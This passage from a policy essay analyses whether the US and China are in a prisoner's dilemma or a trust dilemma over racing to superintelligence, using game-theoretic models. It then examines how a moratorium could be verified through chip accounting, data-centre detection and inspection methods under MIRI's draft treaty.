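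The earlier example with invented numbers, in which racing raises the American chance of finishing first from 50 to 80 percent, can show how much this matters. Suppose that racing does not reduce the winner's 60 percent chance of control, which is the assumption most favourable to racing. Let w be the extra chance of nuclear war caused by racing, and count such a war as 0, the same as loss of control. As before, v is the value of a controlled Chinese victory as a fraction of an American one:

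racing = (1 − w) × 0.6 × (0.8 + 0.2v)

restraint = 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5v)

| Extra chance of nuclear war from racing | Restraint is better if v is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 2 percent | 0.93 |
| 5 percent | 0.84 |
| 10 percent | 0.69 |
| 17 percent | 0.49 |

On these numbers, a 2 percent chance of nuclear war would change few minds. Someone who thought a Chinese victory half as good as an American one would still race unless the extra risk of war reached about 17 percent. But if racing also lowers the chance of control from 60 to 40 percent, the two choices are already close without the risk of war. An extra risk of just over 6 percent then makes restraint better even for someone who considers a Chinese victory as bad as loss of control.

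The danger of war is therefore a moderate objection to racing by itself and a strong one when combined with the danger of losing control. War also becomes more likely the more decisive Chinese leaders think superintelligence would be. Someone who puts the risk at 2 percent because those leaders doubt it would be decisive can't also assume that they are racing to dominate the world with it. Supporters of the race who think China fully shares their view of superintelligence should expect a much higher risk.

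How the United States competes affects this risk. A modest lead in commercial AI gives China little reason to attack, while a secret government project with the declared aim of permanent military superiority gives it strong reason to do so. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making it a higher priority to avoid strategic disaster than to win the race or slow it down. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons. These measures would reduce the harm from a rival's attack or victory and be much less likely to provoke a war than racing to superintelligence.

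## When is it in a country's own interest to stop?

A government that fears war and loss of control may still refuse to stop, because stopping would not make its rival stop. Defenders of racing usually describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer both stopping to both racing. Many critics think it is a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather stop if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will. Which description is right depends largely on how much worse a government thinks losing control of AI would be than coming second.

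### Two dilemmas

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at RAND, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each suspect does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

The next table applies this to AI. The numbers are invented, and each cell gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

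| Prisoner's dilemma | China is restrained | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States is restrained | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| United States races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 7 by racing and 6 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. Racing is better for the United States either way, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 5 each, when they could have had 6 each by both holding back.

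In a trust dilemma, racing against a restrained rival no longer pays:

| Trust dilemma | China is restrained | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States is restrained | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| United States races | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Now the United States prefers restraint if China is restrained, but it still prefers racing if China races. Both countries holding back is a stable outcome, and so is both racing, because neither country can do better by changing course alone. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium. They call this game a stag hunt, after hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone.

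Suppose American inspectors could prove that China had stopped. In the prisoner's dilemma, the United States would still race, because it gains by racing against a restrained China. Inspections could help only if cheating also brought a punishment, or a response fast enough to cancel the gain. In the trust dilemma, the proof would remove the only reason to race. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, argues that an agreement would then not strictly need enforcement, and that the hard part would be assuring each side that the other was complying.

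Some AI executives talk as if they were in a trust dilemma. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so," and Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). But an executive in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to say the same, because he would also want his competitors to stop. The researchers Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence is a trust dilemma because of the dangers of war and loss of control.

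Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that the case for racing has the form of a prisoner's dilemma but think it gets the payoffs wrong. They add that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. If China would copy whatever the United States did, the United States would be choosing between 6 and 5 in the first table, and restraint would be the better choice even there. This is a good objection when each government can see and respond to what the other is doing, but it fails if a country can race in secret for long enough to finish.

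### Knowing how far the rival has got

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first formal model of an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI is safe. If the AI is unsafe, everyone suffers a disaster.

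A safe win is worth 1 to a team, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. For each of three assumptions about what the teams know, the model's solution is the set of safety levels from which no team would want to depart. The risks of disaster below come from setting μ = 2 in the model's formulas.

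| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Disaster is more likely when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other and, more surprisingly, when they know more about their capabilities. Two teams that know nothing about their capabilities take full precautions, because cutting corners would improve their chances too little to justify the risk. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut corners. When everyone's capability is public, a leader that is far ahead can be careful without being overtaken, but if a rival is close enough to overtake it by cutting corners, the leader lowers its own safety until the rival has nothing to gain by trying.

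Inspectors might make both countries hurry by revealing that the race was close. But an agreement to stop requires proof of what a rival is doing, while the model is about knowing how capable the rival is. An inspector might be able to confirm that no large training run was under way without reporting how good the rival's AI was. The model's safest case also requires teams not to know their own capabilities, which is no longer possible because American and Chinese developers constantly test their AI systems against each other's.

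Armstrong and colleagues' model also leaves out two possibilities that matter for a decision to stop: that someone could call off the race, and that even the most hostile teams could consider a disaster worse than losing.

### When the danger outweighs the prize

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) showed how one dilemma can turn into the other. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI and get a payoff of A, while the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of building it, but a country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which stands for the harm from misuse, war between great powers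 and loss of control.

Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, and being first is worth A − B more than being second. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

and in a trust dilemma if c is the larger. The two payoff tables above follow this model with A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so the left side is 2. The first table sets c at 1 and the second at 3, and nothing else differs between them. Two governments could therefore agree about who was ahead and what winning would bring, yet be in different games because they judged the danger differently.

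In this model, a country never has a reason to hold back alone, however large c is, because it bears the cost anyway once its rival accelerates. Holding back also means going more slowly, and somebody still builds AGI, so the model is closer to Amodei's proposal for a slower pace than to a moratorium.

**Gains along the way.** AI earns money long before anyone reaches AGI, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again and again and collect returns in each round. Let p be the probability that AGI does not arrive in a given round, and g the extra return in each such round from accelerating while the other country holds back. If each country has to keep to one pace throughout, mutual restraint is stable only if

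c > (0.5 − x) × (A − B) + g × p ÷ (1 − p)

With a 10 percent chance of AGI per round, p is 0.9 and a country can expect nine rounds of extra returns. Even a small g of 0.2 would then raise the minimum c for stable restraint from 2 to 3.8, so restraint would no longer be stable in the second table, where c is 3. Naudé and Dimitri (2018) similarly found in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* that an intermediate prize increases investment and makes it more likely that somebody builds AGI. They recommended taxing AI to make the contest less profitable.

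Repeated interaction can also help, because a country that breaks an agreement can expect its rival to accelerate in response. If AGI still seems far off, this threat can be enough even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided both countries are better off along the way when both go slowly than when both race. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, since a country that cheats may reach AGI before its rival's response hurts it. The threat also depends on each country being able to detect when the other accelerates. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

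### A model of a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask directly when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. Their model has a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which either races or pauses. A state that pauses takes every precaution, and if it wins, its superintelligence is safe. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Four quantities describe the situation:

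- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything.
- C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, which both states suffer. It can be greater than the value of a safe win.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how reliably the more capable state wins.

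If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If one state races while the other pauses, the effect is the same as adding 0.15 to the racer's capability. Between equal rivals, this raises the racer's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent when σ is 0.1, but only to 68 percent when σ is 0.2.

The appendix derives how large C must be before a state prefers to pause. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both do the same. If the rival pauses, a state should pause too when

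C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

If the rival races, the state should still pause when

C ≥ (0.85 × W ÷ 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1

Four outcomes are possible, depending on which of these conditions each state meets. Both states may pause, or both may race. In the third outcome, the trust dilemma, both pausing and both racing are stable. In the fourth, which the paper calls "subversion", the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races alone. The table, calculated from the formulas, shows where each outcome occurs when W is 1 and σ is 0.1.

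| Capability gap | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C below 1.59 | Trust dilemma, 1.59 to 8.86 | C above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | C below 2.79 | Trust dilemma, 2.79 to 4.31 | C above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | C below 1.35 | Laggard races alone, 1.35 to 3.56 | C above 3.56 |

The bottom row comes closest to what American opponents of a pause fear. At a gap of 0.2, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing while the frontrunner pauses, and it will race unless it puts a very high weight on avoiding catastrophe. But the frontrunner still does better by pausing than by racing too, because it has a 62 percent chance of winning safely. Racing would raise its chance to 88 percent but add a 15 percent risk of catastrophe to every win.

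A pause in the model means that the frontrunner takes full precautions, not that it halts completely, and it can still finish first. If American developers stopped altogether while Chinese developers continued, the American chance of winning would eventually fall to nothing. The model therefore supports a leader going carefully while a follower hurries, but it is much less informative about a leader stopping for years.

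Both thresholds fall when there is less to win. Between equal rivals, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers them from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.81 and 5.91. Anyone who shares James Fearon's doubts about a decisive advantage should therefore expect a moratorium to be easier to sustain. Greater uncertainty also lowers the thresholds, to 0.76 and 2.16 with σ at 0.2 and W back at 1, because cutting corners then adds less to a state's chance of winning. Here σ measures how much luck decides the winner. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formulas one of the two states always succeeds.

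The evidence for the 15 percent risk is also weaker than it looks. The paper bases the figure partly on the large survey of AI researchers, in which 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes. That range is the share of researchers who hold this view, not the probability of catastrophe. An older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent. Neither survey covered how much racing would add to the danger. 15 percent is reasonable as an illustration, but 5 or 30 percent would be about as easy to defend.

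### A simplified case

The thresholds are easier to understand in a simpler case with equal rivals, which none of these papers works out in this form. Suppose a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −C. Each racing programme has a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, independent of the other's. A country that races while its rival pauses wins unless it causes a catastrophe. If both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely.

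| Payoff to one country | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| It races | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.361 − 0.2775C |

If both countries race, the chance that neither programme fails is 0.85 × 0.85, or 72.25 percent. Each country wins in half of those cases, so its chance of winning is about 36.1 percent. The remaining 27.75 percent of cases end in catastrophe.

If the rival pauses, pausing is better when 0.5 is greater than 0.85 − 0.15C, which means C is above about 2.33. If the rival races, pausing is better when C is above about 2.83. The payoffs at three values of C show how the game changes.

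| C | Both pause | Race against a pauser | Pause against a racer | Both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.15 | 0.08 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.475 | −0.375 | −0.33 | Trust dilemma |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.60 | −0.75 | Pausing is always better |

A country whose C is 4 would stop even if its rival kept racing, because the danger added by a second racing programme would outweigh the value of the country's chance of winning. The race argument's rule against unilateral restraint therefore has exceptions, even when the winner takes everything.

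But the thresholds are hard to meet. Earlier examples counted an American victory as 1, loss of control as 0 and a Chinese victory as v. On that scale, C = 2.33 equals v = 0.7, so an American official would have to think a controlled Chinese victory at least 70 percent as good as an American one before a mutual pause became stable. Many officials in Washington don't. If the payoffs are right and the risk is 15 percent, those officials are in a prisoner's dilemma, given their own views. Their refusal to stop is then consistent with those views, although it would leave both countries worse off.

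A different estimate of the risk changes this considerably:

| Risk of each racing programme | Mutual pause is stable if C is above | A lone pause pays if C is above | Mutual pause is stable if v is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 9.5 | 0.9 |
| 15% | 2.33 | 2.83 | 0.7 |
| 30% | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0.4 |

The result also depends on what follows the pause. In the simplified case, a mutual pause is worth only 0.5 because it delays one country's dominance over the other but doesn't prevent it. A lasting moratorium would leave both countries independent. If a government valued such a moratorium at 0.8 of a safe win, a mutual pause would be stable for any C above 0.33, or v above 0.25. A government that races more for protection than for dominance has good reason to value a moratorium that highly.

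*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* makes this assumption, since in its model nothing happens if nobody builds superintelligence. It measures how good winning is and how bad doom is against that outcome. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint becomes stable at a 10 percent risk of doom. If doom is 99 times as bad, a 1 percent risk is enough. How bad losing the race would be doesn't affect this threshold, because nobody loses while both countries are stopped. It affects only what a country does if it expects its rival to race.

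### Does a shared catastrophe cancel out?

Tan (2025) makes the main argument against these results in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In his model, two players decide when to deploy AGI, the winner takes nearly everything, and both suffer if it goes wrong. Waiting doesn't protect a player from catastrophe, because its rival may still cause one. The harm from a catastrophe therefore reduces the payoffs of both deploying first and coming second, and cancels out when the player compares them. As a result, a worse catastrophe doesn't deter either player and only enlarges what Tan calls the "suicide region", the set of conditions in which rational players deploy even though they expect a net loss. He concludes that even a smaller AI disaster would fail as a warning.

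The simplified case can reproduce this effect if we assume that the risk is 15 percent whether one country races or both do. A country facing a racer then gets 0.425 − 0.15C by racing and −0.15C by pausing, so racing is better by 0.425 however large C is. The assumption is somewhat plausible, because whatever made one superintelligence uncontrollable would probably affect another built by similar methods.

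But the cost does not cancel when the rival has stopped. If both pause, nobody causes the catastrophe, so a country that breaks the pause creates a new danger. Mutual restraint is still stable above 2.33. Tan says his model treats the opponent's acceleration as the default, whereas Abraham and colleagues describe players who can still choose whether to race. His argument is therefore convincing for a country that expects its rival to continue regardless, but it does not show that an agreement would fail. Two of his remedies would change the payoffs, one by making developers liable for unsafe deployment and the other by having the winner share the prize, which amounts to lowering W.

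### Companies and governments

All these models treat each country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a president facing an election may prefer a short-term gain to the country's long-term interest. A company can also weigh the danger differently from its country, because a catastrophe ends the company's profits but the company does not bear everyone else's losses.

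*Racing to Ruin* models two companies that each earn more as their own technology improves and less as their rival's does. The most advanced technology creates a risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. When that risk is high enough, each company wants to stop if the other does. If each can immediately see that the other has stopped, they both stop at a definite point. If detection is slow, they stop later than either would like, and if it is very slow, they may never stop. A company also keeps going if it thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops. In the model, if both companies think this, they race until disaster is certain.

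Faster detection can also backfire, at least for a time. With it, a company loses little by waiting for its rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes safe only when detection is fast enough, so an inspection system that improved gradually could make matters worse before it made them better.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model companies that can slow down and speed up again. The danger depends on how far the best model is ahead of safety research. If the danger grows slowly, the companies only race; if it grows quickly, only a slower pace is stable; in between, either can happen. In the slower equilibrium, the leader moves a chosen distance ahead of safety research and then waits, while the follower keeps working until it catches up. The leader is willing to wait because a follower behind the frontier adds no danger and the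 leader can resume at any time. This is more realistic than treating restraint as a single permanent choice. But restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide their strongest models for a while, as American ones already can before release, because a cheater can build up a lead before anyone responds.

These models include only lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if companies also cared about harm to society. But the people who run companies may have private reasons to hurry. A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that fast progress could determine whether a particular person dies of old age or lives more or less for ever. Companies could therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma with one another while their governments were in a trust dilemma. A government that wanted to stop would then have to restrain its own companies before it could promise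 anything to its rival.

### Is the perceived danger rising?

Governments act on the danger they perceive, which may differ greatly from the real danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising and that a stable moratorium may be closer than people assume. They cite the open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the largest models and drew more than 30,000 signatures. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In polls from 2023, 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and 61 percent of Americans thought it posed risks to humanity. Roussel and colleagues also cite President Biden's executive order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries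 signed at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the safety institutes that several governments later set up.

This shows that many people came to worry about AI within about a year, but it is weak evidence of a continuing rise, because each poll asked a different question and asked it only once. The paper's claim that 64 percent of Americans want no superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe comes from a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute. The institute campaigns for a ban, and two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with it. That is no reason to dismiss the poll, but an independent one would be better evidence. The paper also cites a 2023 poll in support, but that poll asked about something else.

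Newer figures are consistent with this. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly. It also cites an October 2025 poll in which 53 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday destroy humanity. An AI agent found both polls for the post. According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government in September 2026 to support international work on the tools needed to slow frontier AI.

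Donald Trump, who would have to make this decision for the United States, revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. His opposition to global regulation suggests that he thinks losing control of AI is far less likely, or would be far less harmful, than it would have to be for these models to favor stopping. A majority of voters who want AI to slow down may eventually change his position, but the government in office judges what is in the national interest.

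Nearly all this evidence also comes from America or Europe, but a moratorium needs both the United States and China. The LessWrong post mentions that Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control" in a recent speech, but its author is unsure what to make of it. In the simplified case, if Washington put C at 2.5 and Beijing put it at 1, China would race whatever the United States did, and the United States, expecting this, would race too. If Washington put C at 4 instead, the United States would pause and China would race alone.

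## How could each side check that the other had stopped?

A government in a trust dilemma would stop if it could be sure that its rival had stopped too. The sixth premise of the race argument is that it could never be sure. AI verification, which means checking that the other parties to an AI agreement comply, is a young field. amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* traces it to a paper that researchers from companies, universities and think tanks published in 2020, about a month before OpenAI released GPT-3. Several teams have since designed whole inspection systems. Their work suggests that governments could already check a complete halt at large data centres, though at a high price. Checking a rule that allows some AI work and forbids the rest would take years of preparation.

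*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed plan for a moratorium. It is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher and colleagues presented a shorter version with the same limits at a conference in 2026. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto, and a technical body would organise the inspections.

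### Why count chips?

Developers need algorithms, data and compute to build AI. An algorithm can fit on a few sheets of paper and a data set on a shelf of hard drives, so inspectors would be very unlikely to find either. Electricity is easier to detect, but factories and towns use it too. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose accounting for compute, because AI chips take up space and have fewer other uses than electricity.

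Very few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs the great majority of them, and TSMC manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Probably only two or three factories run the process behind most AI chips, and two or three companies dominate the special memory they need. The chips also use a lot of power. An H100, the Nvidia chip researchers often use as a unit of measurement, draws 700 watts, which Scher and colleagues compare to the power use of an average American home. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of them needs as much electricity as a small city.

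Counting chips is useful only while advanced AI needs a lot of them, and it is hard to define which chips count as "AI chips". Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that the most powerful gaming processors are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so an agreement might have to cover them or limit what they can do. China is also building its own chip supply chain, and would have to let inspectors into its factories.

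Inspectors need to know what happens in the data centres. Testing the models that companies release would be simpler, but it would not cover unreleased models, and a dishonest developer might recognise a test and fake the answers.

### What the draft treaty would forbid

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. MIRI's draft sets three limits on training and a fourth on how many chips anyone may keep outside inspected sites.

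| Limit | Rule |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may train a new model with more than this |
| 10²³ FLOP | Nobody may give a model from before the agreement more additional training than this |
| 10²² FLOP | Developers must report any larger run in advance and get approval |
| 16 H100s, or chips with the same total speed | Owners must keep any larger cluster at a declared and monitored site |

DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the strictest limit, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit. People could keep using those models. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous, and because better algorithms produce more capable models from the same amount of training.

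A limit on compute is a substitute for a direct limit on danger. Under the ideal agreement in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), regulators might approve a system only after its developer had made a convincing case that it was safe, but researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to say what such a case should contain. Inspectors can check a numerical compute limit without first agreeing on what counts as dangerous. The United States and the Soviet Union also chose a numerical limit in 1974, capping underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

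### How small a cluster is worth registering?

The time a developer needs for a training run is

time = FLOP in the run ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second at a common level of precision, so at 40 percent utilisation it does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second. With 10,000 of these chips, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes

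10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 250,000 seconds

or about three days. The next table gives the same calculation for other clusters. Scher and colleagues get shorter times because they assume less precise arithmetic, which the chips do twice as fast, and 50 percent utilisation. The last column shows when they expect inspectors to have clusters of that size under monitoring, counting from the day the agreement takes effect.

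| Chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time on MIRI's assumptions | Under monitoring by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 290 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | Year 2 |

Except at the very largest sites, each deadline comes just before a cluster of that size could finish a forbidden run, even on MIRI's faster estimate. The schedule is therefore well designed, but it doesn't match the treaty text, which gives countries only 120 days to register every cluster above the limit.

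The smallest cluster worth registering depends on how long governments want a secret run to take. If they wanted any forbidden run to take at least a month, they could ignore clusters of fewer than about 950 chips. The threshold falls to about 80 chips for a year and 16 for five years. At MIRI's faster speed, a run on 16 chips would take two years.

Sixteen chips is a reasonable limit. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals own one. A lower limit would cover many more owners but prevent very little. Someone who spent five years training a model on 16 chips would end up with a weaker model than those anyone could download in 2025, unless better algorithms made the training far more productive in the meantime.

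The limit on further training of existing models is much harder to enforce by registering chip owners. Sixteen chips could reach 10²³ FLOP in about six months, or in ten weeks on MIRI's assumptions, so an owner could break the limit without having to register. To make a violation take two years on MIRI's assumptions, governments would have to register anyone with two chips. They would probably have to rely on other evidence instead.

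Small clusters also become a risk if their owners can combine them. Sixty clusters of 16 chips, working together without losing efficiency, would finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. The draft treaty counts chips as one cluster if they sit in the same place, work together on a task or are connected at more than 25 gigabits a second, well above ordinary internet speeds. It also restricts research into training across scattered sites. Harack and colleagues start from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will learn to train large models this way with little loss of efficiency. If they do, governments would have to watch small data centres as well as large ones.

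Baker and colleagues propose a higher threshold than MIRI's. They want to check activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and they suggest that governments could raise the threshold to hundreds of thousands of chips. This would intrude on far fewer people. But 2,000 chips running for two months do about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a system built to that standard could miss a training run several times MIRI's limit. Such a system would be better suited to an agreement to slow the most advanced developers than to a moratorium with MIRI's thresholds.

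### Counting chips from the factory to the data centre

An inspection system would start with declarations. Each country would list every cluster above the limit, with its location, the type and number of its chips and, where available, their serial numbers. It would update the list every 90 days. Governments could do this now, because it requires only the legal power to demand the information. Owners could leave sites out, but inspectors would have a definite list to check. The locations are less sensitive than they may seem, given that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

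Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would then monitor the factories that make processors and memory, and follow new chips through packaging, testing and assembly to a declared site. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Even broken chips would stay in the inventory until inspectors had overseen their destruction, since someone might repair them.

This would catch chips that disappear between the factory and the data centre, but not chips from a factory that nobody knew about. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent by letting American and Soviet inspectors watch the exits of former missile plants for 13 years. They could weigh large vehicles and sometimes X-ray them. Chips are harder to inspect than missiles because they are smaller and it is hard to tell from the outside what they can do, but far fewer factories can make them than can make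 most things of that size. Taiwan would have to cooperate without joining as a recognised state, as it already does when it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear facilities under a special arrangement.

Millions of chips have already left the factory and are harder to count. Investigators could start today by collecting several years of sales records from chipmakers and server companies, comparing them with customs records, and asking each buyer where the chips are now. This would find many honest owners who had failed to register and show roughly how many chips were missing.

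Smuggled chips are the main weakness in verification. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. The Chinese government may not know where all of them are, so even an honest declaration could be incomplete. Investigators would have to trace chips through black markets and repair shops as well as official sales.

An inventory of AI chips can have small gaps and still keep a country far from superintelligence, as long as developers still need enormous training runs to get there. China may have added a million or more AI chips in 2024. If inspectors missed one in a thousand of them, those 1,000 or so chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, but this would only produce a model of a size that already exists. A run 100 times larger would take the same chips about eight years.

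### Searching for undeclared data centres

A data centre with more than 10,000 H100s is hard to hide. It needs a large building and an electrical substation, and it gives off a lot of heat. Analysts can spot all three in ordinary and thermal satellite images, and they can also follow the transmission lines to the site. An operator could bury the lines, but the digging would take a long time and would be visible from space. Intelligence agencies probably already know where most of these sites are.

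Satellites and power records don't show what is inside a building. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants use amounts of electricity comparable to data centres, so Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting all of them to make sure that nobody has converted one into a data centre. Inspectors would recognise a data centre immediately once inside.

These methods help less with smaller sites. A thousand chips draw about 700 kilowatts, which could go unnoticed on an industrial estate. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors could reliably find clusters of that size, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be very hard to find. At that scale, the evidence has to come from sales records, smugglers, informants, and the technicians who install servers and cooling equipment.

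Spies could help at every size. A government can use them without its rival's permission, and probably will, whatever the agreement says. But as Baker and colleagues note, other countries can't easily check what an intelligence agency claims to know, and the agency may not want to reveal how it knows. Harack and colleagues think governments can use spying to check whether declarations are complete, but not to get a reliable, continuous view of what a rival's data centres compute.

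The draft treaty provides for a challenge inspection when a building is under suspicion. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and until then officials from another country could search the people and vehicles leaving it. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

The procedure is seriously flawed because either the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Both are first members of the Executive Council, and every member must agree to a challenge inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as the model, avoids this by letting an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. A veto would still be informative, and Baker and colleagues observe that governments could presume a violation when a country refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear inspections. But a government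 might also refuse because the building held an unrelated military secret.

### Checking what the declared chips do

Nuclear inspection is an obvious model. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through the IAEA's methods one by one to see what AI inspectors could learn from them. The agency monitors more than 700 facilities with about 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation detectors and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. AI inspectors could use cameras and seals to check that nobody had moved or tampered with the chips. But a chip looks the same whether it is running a permitted chatbot or training a prohibited successor, whereas nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, which is a good indication of whether the material could be used in a bomb.

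Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four questions:

- Did the owner describe the declared work accurately?
- Did that work follow the rules?
- Did the declared chips do any other work?
- Are there other chips that nobody declared?

A verification system is about as strong as its weakest check, because a country that wants to cheat will do it in the way inspectors are least able to detect. Perfect monitoring of declared data centres would achieve little if a country could easily hide another one.

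The table lists the main methods inspectors could use to answer the first three questions. "Inference" means using a finished model, as opposed to training it.

| Method | What it can detect or prevent | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the chips off and watch them | Any use at all | Chips somewhere else | Works today, but also stops permitted uses |
| Slow the connections between chips | Large training runs, while inference continues | Training methods that need less communication | Works with the algorithms of 2025 |
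| Measure power and heat | Heavy work that the owner has not reported | Small amounts of work, and forbidden work that resembles permitted work | Needs development |
| Repeat part of the declared work | False descriptions of a run | Code or data that someone designed to fool the check | Needs development and computers that both sides trust |
| Record traffic between chips | Data that does not fit the declaration | Work that bypasses the recording device | Needs development |
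| Use security features inside the chips | Almost everything a chip does | Hidden flaws in the chip itself | Some chips have basic versions |

The first two methods explain why the teams seem to disagree about whether countries could verify an agreement today. Scher and colleagues believe that their draft treaty for MIRI would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. Harack and colleagues say that countries couldn't verify rules on data centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. The MIRI treaty needs less technology because it would put inspectors in the data centres permanently and require owners to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors can't verify. Harack and colleagues want to check detailed rules while ordinary and even secret work continues.

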